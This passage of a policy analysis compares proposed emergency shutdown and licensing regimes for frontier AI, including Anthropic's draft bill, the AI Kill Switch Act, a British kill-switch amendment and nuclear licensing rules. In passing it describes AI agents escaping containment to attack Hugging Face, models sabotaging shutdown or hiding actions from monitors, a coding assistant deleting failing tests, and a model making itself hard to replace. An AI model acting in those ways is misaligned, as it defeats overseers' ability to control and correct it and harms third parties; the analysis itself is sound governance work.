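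ARI's official stops the model 19 hours before the poisoning could start. Anthropic's procedure stops it five hours before if the evaluator is quick, but almost five days too late if the evaluator is slow. In the slow case, the evaluator takes 120 of the 138 hours and the judge takes only six. Anthropic could therefore make its procedure much faster and still require a judge's approval, by obliging evaluators to report an imminent danger as soon as they see it. The department might also hear from the developer first, because the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

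Suppose the examiner really had misread the records. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge might spot the mistake, and the model would keep running. Under ARI's blueprint, the model would stop on Friday at 5 p.m., and the government would have until 5 p.m. on Monday to go to court. If Congress set the fixed period at 14 days, a mistaken order could last 17 days without a judge's approval. After the June order, Anthropic waited 18 days to get its models back.

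### The cost of delay and the cost of a mistake

In the example, going to court first takes an extra 14 hours if the evaluator is quick, while reviewing the decision later can leave a harmless model switched off for 17 days (408 hours).

Suppose that half of all proposed stops are mistaken and that judges always recognize the mistakes. Letting the official act first is better if an hour's delay in a real emergency does more than about 29 times (408 ÷ 14) as much expected harm as an hour of a mistaken stop. If nine in ten proposed stops are mistaken, the threshold rises to about 262 times. In either case, a threat to a city's water would easily justify letting the official act first, but a minor flaw in a model's safeguards might not.

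If the court had to rule within 72 hours of the order, the first figure would fall from 29 to about 5, so the period that ARI left blank matters a great deal. Judges will also miss some mistakes, especially if they hear only the government's side in the middle of the night, which weakens the case for asking them first.

### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected early responses to the bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. One of the angriest came from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who thought the bill would protect the public from catastrophes less well than existing law does. He objected that the Secretary would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider how stopping the model would harm the developer and others, but not the harm of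 letting it run. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and Calvin read another provision as preventing states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model.

Courts already consider the harm to a defendant before they grant an injunction, so that part of the draft is not a major departure. A judge who had found an imminent risk of mass death would be unlikely to let the model run to protect the developer's revenue. The requirement to rule out alternatives is a more serious obstacle. A developer could keep proposing new filters or restrictions, and the Secretary would have to show that each would fail. That is hardest when nobody understands why the model is dangerous, which is also when an emergency power matters most.

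Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave a more mixed verdict. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. Under the draft, auditors would work continuously and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act, although Bullock thought the access rules might violate constitutional limits on searches. But he found the draft much weaker on emergency shutdowns and on letting officials write new rules. He acknowledged that this might be because a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse those two powers. Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes that a reasonable concern. Bullock later added that, without licences, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

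Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and that a power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the standard for using the power must not be so high that officials can never meet it.

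Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. He also noted that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. American safety law has precedents for both designs. The Labor Department must ask a court to shut down a dangerous factory, but a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can order the miners out immediately.

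Cimino also pointed to two changes Anthropic made after the summer's incidents. The draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, and it would require developers to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Anthropic's June framework, on which the draft is based, made a loss of control reportable only if it caused death or injury. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but Mowshowitz is right that the attack fell far short of the threshold for stopping a model.

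Some critics wanted a stronger bill, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, objected that the draft would classify too many systems as frontier models and harm start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

### Whether the government would keep its other powers

Cimino wrote that the court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". This appears to conflict with the draft, which, according to CNA, explicitly prohibits any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

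The prohibition would still let the Pentagon refuse to buy Claude, because excluding a supplier does not suspend its model. But it would seem to apply if another department tried to halt a training run under the Defense Production Act or an emergency law. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent clause covers only restrictions based substantially on catastrophic risk, while the prohibition CNA describes has no such limit.

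Export controls are a harder case because the Commerce Department runs them, so the ban on other agencies does not apply. Yet Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce could not stop a model by itself even after finding an imminent risk. If the department repeated its June order, it could argue that it was only restricting exports, and the developer could reply that the order had shut down its model without a judge's approval. Unless the bill expressly preserved export controls, a court would have to decide. Cimino's claim therefore holds for powers over purchases, may hold for exports, and is doubtful for powers that would stop a model directly.

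The draft would affect state powers too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Mowshowitz considers the draft weaker than that framework. Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. This answers only part of Calvin's objection, since a state could require a company to have an off switch but still not be allowed to order the company to use it.

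Anthropic also promised to reconsider the harm threshold and the procedure for blocking models, and to propose ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. It had not presented a final version by 22 October, according to iXBT. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the original terms on 5 November.

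## Shutdown orders and the means to obey them

An order to stop a model achieves nothing if nobody can carry it out. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days after staff rebuilt the service the agents had misused, and Anthropic could not switch off Claude once the Pentagon was running it. To stop a widely used model safely, a company may have to find every copy, move the hospitals and banks that depend on it to an alternative, and keep the records that investigators will need.

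Companies can prepare to shut down a model without knowing why it will have to stop. In guidance quoted by the House of Lords Library, British officials told regulators that being able to interrupt a system is "vital" however safe or autonomous it is. Two proposals from 2026 sought to make this preparation a legal duty. A bill in the US Congress puts the duty on developers, while an amendment in the British Parliament put it on data centres.

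### The American bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. It would cover only systems developed with computing power that has a market price above $100 million. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

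Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that relies on it to an earlier version. A company could take any of these steps without knowing what had gone wrong. If a model began sending strange commands to power stations, for example, the company could block those commands while its engineers looked for the cause.

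The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that one of four incidents had occurred:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

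These triggers cover far more than the FRONTIER Act's. They do not require a foreseeable risk or a single incident, and three of them do not require any harm. The hypothetical model that stole $2 billion in 20,000 small thefts would qualify. So would the model that made itself hard to replace, if someone could show that it was pursuing that goal.

The term "loss of control" is so broad that an official could find an example almost any day. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against a shutdown over something so minor is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

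The triggers are narrow in one respect, because an incident must already have happened. If tests showed that a model could disable hospital computers, the Secretary could not issue an order until the model did so or caused some other incident. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The department could reply that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, supports that reply, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

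### Carrying out an American order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The bill does not require a hearing for the developer. After receiving an order, the developer must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can restart the model if the order turns out to be a mistake.

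The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal, and the order stays in force while the company waits. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without first waiting for a second, final order as the FRONTIER Act would require. The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not specify when the Secretary must lift it.

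A developer could face fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, even the higher fine is little more than a third of one day's revenue.

A more serious weakness is that the bill waives penalties for any technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism that fails in an emergency could be such a defect. The bill does not expressly require drills, so a company might discover the fault only when it tried to obey an order, and would then have 30 days to repair it. Congress could require regular tests and limit the grace period to faults that companies find during them.

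The AI Kill Switch Act would also clash with the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would bar Homeland Security from ordering a shutdown because of an imminent catastrophic risk, since the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to the Commerce Secretary's emergency power. Homeland Security could order shutdowns only for lesser incidents. But developers would still have to maintain the means of stopping their models, which would help them obey the Commerce Secretary's orders too.

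### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled the British proposal as *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill is the government's plan to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the amendment, and the campaign group ControlAI helped propose it, as the group explains in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

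The amendment would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A risk was catastrophic if it had a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

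This definition did not require a certain number of deaths or list kinds of behaviour, so it could have covered failures that nobody had described. But the danger had to come through a compromised network, so the minister could not have used the power if a model taught someone to make a deadly virus. The AI system also had to be available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which would have excluded a prototype that a developer used only internally.

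Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been a crime. An exercise can begin with the order, so nobody has to invent a realistic account of how an AI system fails. It might still reveal that the only engineer who knows the procedure is away, or that a hospital's backup relies on the same data centre.

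Restarting would have been harder than shutting down, because a data centre would first have had to report the incident and take measures to prevent another. People can stop a machine they do not understand, but they need some idea of the cause to prevent a recurrence. After a false alarm there might be nothing to fix, and the amendment did not explain how the data centre could then reopen.

The minister would have had seven days to report an order to Parliament and would have had to try to arrange a debate in both houses. The High Court could have cancelled or changed measures the government took to enforce an order, such as closing a building because officials believed its operator was disobeying. It could also have ordered compensation for those measures, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention. An operator that obeyed at once would have had to use ordinary judicial review, in which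 judges rarely award compensation.

### What Britain did instead

The House of Commons debated the amendment along with many others on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill moved to the House of Lords the next day without the amendment. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords, arguing that ministers had no clear authority to order an emergency shutdown.

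The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a government spokesperson told reporters that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. By November, TechRadar's opinion article *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* described the proposal as gone.

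Yet ministers were seeking other broad powers in the same bill. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using or disable a supplier's product if its use could endanger national security, even if the supplier is abroad. A minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect an American model, though the model would keep running for everyone else. This trigger is looser than Sobel's because it requires neither a catastrophic risk nor an already compromised network.

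*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a further clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make developers test their models. Ministers had decided to ask for information about models and control over who uses them, but had declined a dedicated power to stop a model.

### The developer or the data centre

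A developer can stop a single model or user account in every country where it controls the servers. A data centre's operator controls the electricity and the network connections, but may not know which models its customers are running, so it might have to disconnect a whole customer or building. But the operator can act when the developer refuses, is based abroad or has lost control of its own systems. A model that has learned to interfere with its developer's software would also have much more difficulty restoring the power.

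Neither proposal sets a deadline for the stop itself. Cutting the power is quick, but it erases the computers' working memory, which investigators may need, and leaves no time to move other services. A developer that has prepared and rehearsed can stop a model through software almost as quickly and keep its records.

An order to the developer affects the people and companies that use its model, while closing a data centre can also take down hospital records, shops and government websites that have nothing to do with AI. In the Commons debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited estimates that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. An order against one of their sites could therefore affect many organizations.

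An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a 10-hour stop would prevent a disaster costing £1 billion. The model is worth £1 million an hour to its users, and the same data centre hosts other services worth £9 million an hour. Stopping only the model costs £10 million, which is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1%. Closing the data centre costs £100 million, so the probability must be above 10%. If half of the danger comes from copies running elsewhere, closing the data centre prevents only half of the expected harm, and the threshold rises to 20%.

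Neither kind of order reaches every copy:

| Where the model is running | Order to the developer | Order to a British data centre |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers in Britain | Stops it and can spare other services | Stops it but may stop other services too |
| The developer's servers abroad | Stops it if the developer obeys | No effect |
| A stolen copy on rented computers in Britain | No effect | Stops it if officials can find it |
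| Published weights on computers around the world | Stops only the developer's own copies | Stops only the copies in that data centre |

Sobel's wording might have missed the stolen copy, because thieves would be unlikely to offer it to the public or to essential services. The American bill may also miss companies that only publish weights for others to download, because it covers companies that offer a model through an online service or something similar. The department must consider how companies release weights when it updates the bill's definitions each year, but no rule can recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

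In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Ted Lieu argued that the bill should pass in 2026 because models whose weights the developer keeps to itself were already hacking other companies without authorization. These are also the models that a developer can most easily switch off.

### Whether a national switch is worth having

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathized with the British government's decision. In Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), he argued that a single country cannot make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers and the infrastructure they use. This objection applies particularly to Britain because, as Smith notes, it has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones.

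The objection is strong if the aim is to prevent superintelligence by switching off British computers. It is weaker if the aim is to stop a model in a British data centre from attacking British hospitals, since that would help even if other models kept running abroad. It is also much weaker in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. An American order can affect British users too, as the June order did when Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over Britain (*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). His company would gain from his proposed remedy, buying British, but the June order supports his point.

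The TechRadar article, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, raises a different objection, that shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent, because large organizations run thousands of connected models and services. It argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the 2026 break-ins, and that companies should instead know which passwords and network connections each agent can use, so they can withdraw each one individually.

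That is good advice, and several of the milder steps in the American bill resemble it. But a shutdown can still limit an attack it did not prevent. OpenAI's agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, and a shutdown order on the first day could have spared Hugging Face much of the damage if anyone had noticed the attack by then. A shutdown power is therefore much more useful with monitoring and fast reporting than by itself. The American bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for an official to stop an attack in progress.

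Clement-Jones presented the British power as a last resort and a "democratically accountable" way to stop a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. But the accountability would have come largely after the event. A minister who wanted to silence critics could have closed a data centre that hosted their websites, alleged an AI emergency, and explained the closure to Parliament a week later. Under the American bill, an official could use a trivial loss of control as a pretext against a disfavoured company, which would have to persuade a court that the order was disproportionate.

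Foreign powers and hackers, as well as officials, might misuse the equipment. In the debate on Sobel's amendment, the chair of Parliament's committee on national security strategy said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A foreign power could have disabled much of their public transport. If every large data centre had a line through which a minister could order it to close, hackers would try to send a false order. Operators could confirm each order through a separate channel and rehearse rejecting forged ones, but each check would delay a real order.

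## Licences whose conditions can change

Under the emergency powers in the American and British bills, a developer is free to run a model until an official finds a reason to stop it. A licence requirement makes the developer get permission first, so a regulator that does not understand a new model can withhold permission without naming a danger.

Once the regulator grants a licence, the default reverses again, and the holder may carry on unless the regulator has a reason to interfere. A licence with permanent terms would protect a developer from new requirements even if dangers came to light later. How well licensing deals with unforeseen dangers therefore depends on whether the regulator can change the conditions afterwards and how it learns that it should. The rules for American nuclear reactors cover both questions in detail.

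### Conditions in every reactor licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the official collection of federal agencies' rules, many of the NRC's standard terms "are conditions in every nuclear power reactor operating license". An archived NRC copy of these terms says that the NRC can suspend, revoke or modify a licence "for cause", and that the government can take control of a plant in a war or national emergency declared by Congress. At any time before the licence expires, the NRC can also demand written answers under oath to help it decide whether to change or withdraw the licence.

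In March 2026 the NRC adopted a new framework for reactors of any design. Under its *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, later statutes, rules and orders can change a licence's requirements. Some terms work in stages. For example, if the NRC finds a plant's emergency planning inadequate, the operator has four months to correct it before the NRC decides whether to close the plant.

Each plant also has technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and what the operator must do if it fails. NRC guidance from 2013 gives the example of accumulators, tanks of water that help cool the reactor in an accident. If the boron concentration in one tank is wrong, the operator has 72 hours to correct it. If the operator does not, it has six more hours to shut the reactor down. If required equipment fails in a way the specifications do not address, a catch-all provision requires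 a shutdown within seven hours. The drafters therefore did not have to imagine every combination of failures. An AI licence could similarly require a developer to suspend any model that behaved in a way the developer's safety framework did not cover.

The operator has some discretion too. In an emergency it may depart from the specifications if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously provide it. It must then report what it did.

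### New requirements for existing plants

A power to change conditions recreates the problem Grossman and Hart described, because a company that expects a regulator to take away its gains will invest less. Reactor owners are especially exposed, since they cannot move a finished plant. The NRC therefore limits its power with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* rule. A backfit is a change to a plant, its procedures or its organization that results from a new or reinterpreted requirement. To require one, the NRC must normally show in a documented analysis that the change would substantially increase safety or security, and that the increase justifies the cost, including any output lost while the plant is closed.

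The NRC does not have to pass this test if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or to make the plant comply with existing requirements. Suppose an extra pump would cost $30 million. If it would only slightly reduce an already tiny risk, the NRC could not require it. If the plant would not be adequately safe without the pump, the NRC would have to require it, whatever the cost. In an urgent case it could issue the order first and document its reasons afterwards. The NRC can also redefine how much protection is adequate without applying the cost test, so it can respond to a danger that nobody knew about when the plant opened.

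A regulator of frontier models could copy this division between improvements, which it would have to justify, and a safety minimum, which it would have to enforce. But it would need a way to measure safety. Engineers can estimate how much a pump reduces the chance of a radiation release, but it is much harder to estimate how much monitoring a model's reasoning reduces the chance of a catastrophe. An AI regulator might rarely be able to pass the cost test, and would then be tempted to call every new demand necessary for adequate protection. It would also have to work faster than a nuclear regulator, because a reactor runs for decades, while a developer may replace a model before the analysis is finished.

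### The "unanalyzed condition"

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* give an operator eight hours to tell the NRC that its plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The duty applies even if nobody is hurt and no radiation escapes. The operator must also send a written report within 60 days under the *Licensee event report system*, giving the cause if known, the safety consequences and any planned corrections.

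This trigger can catch events that a list of dangers would miss because nobody foresaw them. Part of the reason to report a condition is that the operator has not studied it. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024) give examples such as pockets of gas or steam that could prevent the reactor from cooling, and missing fire barriers between two backup systems.

A neighbouring rule on damaged safety barriers similarly covers failures of the metal tubes around nuclear fuel that "exceed expected values" or have unexpected causes. At one plant, measurements suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had failed, but inspectors found about 300, spread over 136 of the plant's 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from an earlier repair had worn holes in the rods. The rule did not need to mention debris to cover this case, because far more rods had failed than the operator expected.

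After notifying the NRC of an event, an operator must also immediately report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such duty.

Taken literally, "unanalyzed" would cover too many conditions. For example, two unrelated safety components may be out of service on the same day, one for maintenance and one with a small fault, and nobody may have studied that combination. The NRC asks for a report only if the components work together or the effect on safety is significant, and it lets operators use engineering judgment to decide. NRC staff once proposed to stop requiring reports of every condition outside a plant's design basis, because some of the reports mattered little for safety, and the current rules no longer contain that requirement. According to an NRC paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry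 association, petitioned the agency in 2018 to abolish all notifications of non-emergency events, but the duty to report an unanalyzed condition was still in force in July 2026.

However, the NRC has made it easier to report late. Its 2013 guidance stated that an operator in doubt should report, and described a plant where tests had confirmed four fuel leaks and suggested 12 more. The operator notified the NRC, found that the 12 were false readings, and withdrew the report. The 2024 guidance uses the same case to show that an operator need not report until it finishes its evaluation. This reduces false alarms, but a company can now delay a report by investigating slowly, as it can under California's AI law. The NRC tries to prevent this by expecting the pace of the evaluation to reflect how serious the problem might be.

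### What someone has to analyse first

A reactor's condition can be called "unanalyzed" only if someone has analysed other conditions. To obtain a reactor licence, a company must submit a safety analysis that covers normal operation and possible accidents. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a plant's "design bases" to include requirements that engineers derive from studying a postulated accident. For example, they can assume that a pipe breaks and calculate how much cooling water the plant would need. A later discovery is alarming when it undermines such a calculation.

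Frontier developers have nothing comparable. They test a model for selected abilities, but users can give it almost any instruction, and nobody has worked out how it will respond to most instructions. Nearly everything the model does is therefore unanalyzed. If Congress copied the nuclear rule unchanged, developers would have to report all the time, or hardly ever if they could decide for themselves what was significant.

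One solution would be to analyse the barriers around a model rather than the model itself. Before a test, the developer could record which computers the model can reach, how its copies can communicate and what scores it expects. It would then have to report any departure from this record that significantly weakened a safeguard. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' message board and internet access within hours of recognizing them. Nobody would have had to predict an attack or show that the agents had deceived anyone. The rule would be much less useful against a model that stayed inside every barrier and gave subtly bad advice.

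### From the 2023 proposals to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Licensing was one of the main proposals for frontier AI in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take a licence away. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences for developing and releasing models as the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent licensing body. A month later, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in effect asked for a reserved power when they argued in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that governments must be prepared to license exceptionally capable future models and to pause their development.

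The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is more limited. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

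Under the bill, officials would estimate how likely a system was to escape control, deceive its developer or threaten critical infrastructure, and would give the developer a report. The bill sets no standard that a system has to meet, and officials could not refuse a release over bad results. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers would have to hand over information or face penalties.

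Officials might also gain more control than the bill's sponsors intended. The bill sets no deadline for finishing tests and does not define participation, so an official could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, or could keep asking for more material. The department could not fail a system, but it might delay one for months, and the bill provides no special appeal procedure.

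The ban on release applies only when a developer gives others access, so internal use could continue. But the duty to participate begins when the developer takes steps to start training. Officials could therefore have demanded the weights of the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, if its training had crossed the threshold. The list of incidents for officials to study is broad, and includes cases in which a system pursues unintended goals or is harmful because it behaves unpredictably. Yet the bill does not require developers to report such incidents when they happen.

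Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The department could take up to 90 days to start the programme, so it might have only nine months of results by then. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Congress would still have to pass another law before the government could take over a developer on that basis. The bill provides no new money, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

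### Thresholds that stop tracking danger

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Like a new law, a joint resolution must pass both houses and then either be signed by the President or get enough votes to override a veto. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's computation threshold itself.

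*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that such numbers go out of date quickly. Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its abilities depended heavily on how much computation it used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Many copies of a small model working together may also be more dangerous than one large model.

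Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a particular ability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 2.2 × 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. Over the same period, cheaper chips would let more companies train ordinary models above it, so the regulator would supervise those models while missing some dangerous ones.

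Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation spent on generating artificial training data or on a failed training run. If a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the law should cover the second model. Developers can use any answer to these questions to stay just under the limit, and states may choose different answers.

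Legislators could instead base the threshold on dangerous behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for it. Hart noticed the same problem with founders who lose control after success. Dangerous behaviour is also likely to appear during training, when it is hardest to measure.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's size to decide whether regulation covers it. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. A regulator could then start asking questions without first deciding which models were dangerous. Companies also change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

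American financial regulation often covers whole companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Some dangers in AI also come from the company rather than from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for misbehaviour. A developer might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk would depend partly on the developer's other software and staff. A licence for the whole company could include conditions on all of these, which a licence for one model might not cover.

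A spending threshold can also go out of date. If the cost of developing a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds every year, a company could eventually develop it for far less than $1 billion, perhaps by copying published methods. A large company might also stay below the threshold by dividing its research among affiliates, unless the law counted their spending together. Congress could combine the two approaches by covering every company above the threshold and letting officials add a smaller company if its model showed a dangerous ability. This would bring back some of the incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, but only for companies below the threshold.

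Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger for choosing whom to regulate, but they deliberately leave open what the regulation should require. The requirements could range from simple disclosure to a full licence.

### Delay, incumbents and expertise

Nuclear regulation also shows how licensing can slow an industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites figures showing that regulators had approved only two plants under the previous framework since 1989. Reactors are also very expensive to build, so licensing is only part of the explanation. But the NRC itself now wants to move faster. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that new rules usually allow 18 months for the most complex contested cases and 12 for simpler ones. A developer that finished a model in June 2026 and waited 18 months for permission could not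 release it until December 2027, when it would probably be obsolete.

The NRC proposed a much larger revision in July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman said the 553-page proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal covers the part of the regulations that contains the backfitting and reporting rules, so those could change too.

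A licence can also protect the companies that already have one from new competitors. If an application cost $20 million, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of one year's sales on it, while a start-up that had raised $50 million would spend 40% of that money before it had sold anything. Established developers therefore have a reason to support demanding rules, whatever they think of the danger. A high spending threshold would exempt the start-up, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a major advantage.

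Regulators also need people who understand what they are licensing. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes Bradley Crowell, a commissioner at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, telling Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". A new AI regulator would probably have a worse staffing problem than this agency, which has half a century of experience, because it would have to compete with developers' salaries. Without expert staff, it might approve whatever developers proposed or, for fear of blame, refuse whatever it did not understand.

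### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They argue that nobody knows when AI will transform society or how best to govern it, but that an agency takes a long time to build. They therefore want governments to start hiring experts, collecting information, protecting whistleblowers and testing models before knowing which rules will be needed. They reject a strictly precautionary approach partly because it gives little guidance on what to regulate when the risks are uncertain.

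Building a capable agency in advance can be worthwhile even if strict regulation never becomes necessary. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency costs $300 million a year and takes three years to build, and that each year of delay in an emergency would cause $10 billion of expected harm. Having the agency ready would then prevent $30 billion of expected harm in an emergency. Keeping it for ten years would cost $3 billion, which would be worth spending if the chance of needing it in that time was above 10%. If each year of delay would cause $100 billion of expected harm, a chance above 1% would be enough.

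Winter and Bullock also want officials to be able to update legal definitions faster than a legislature can. This would help with computation thresholds, but an official who can change the definition of a frontier model could use that power to exempt a favoured company or catch a disliked one. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring published reasons and letting affected companies challenge a change in court. It could also let a change take effect at once and remain in force unless Congress rejected it within a set time. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, the old threshold would stay in place if Congress were deadlocked.

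Bullock (2026) tells critics who want strict rules now that preparation is still better than doing nothing. A libertarian might object that a prepared government will find too many reasons to use its powers. Bullock admits that officials could abuse new powers, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. The June order against Anthropic supports that reply only in part. Hiring more technical staff might have helped officials judge the jailbreak, but would not by itself have made them disclose their criteria.

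Preparation also doesn't settle when to start regulating. Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation a matter of national security. If the government waits for agreement, developers can proceed. Congress could settle the question earlier by passing a licensing law that takes effect only after a specified event, such as an independent finding that a model has escaped its developer's control. This would give companies time to prepare and the agency time to hire, but Congress would again have to choose a trigger before knowing what the danger would look like.

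## Step-in rights: taking over a company

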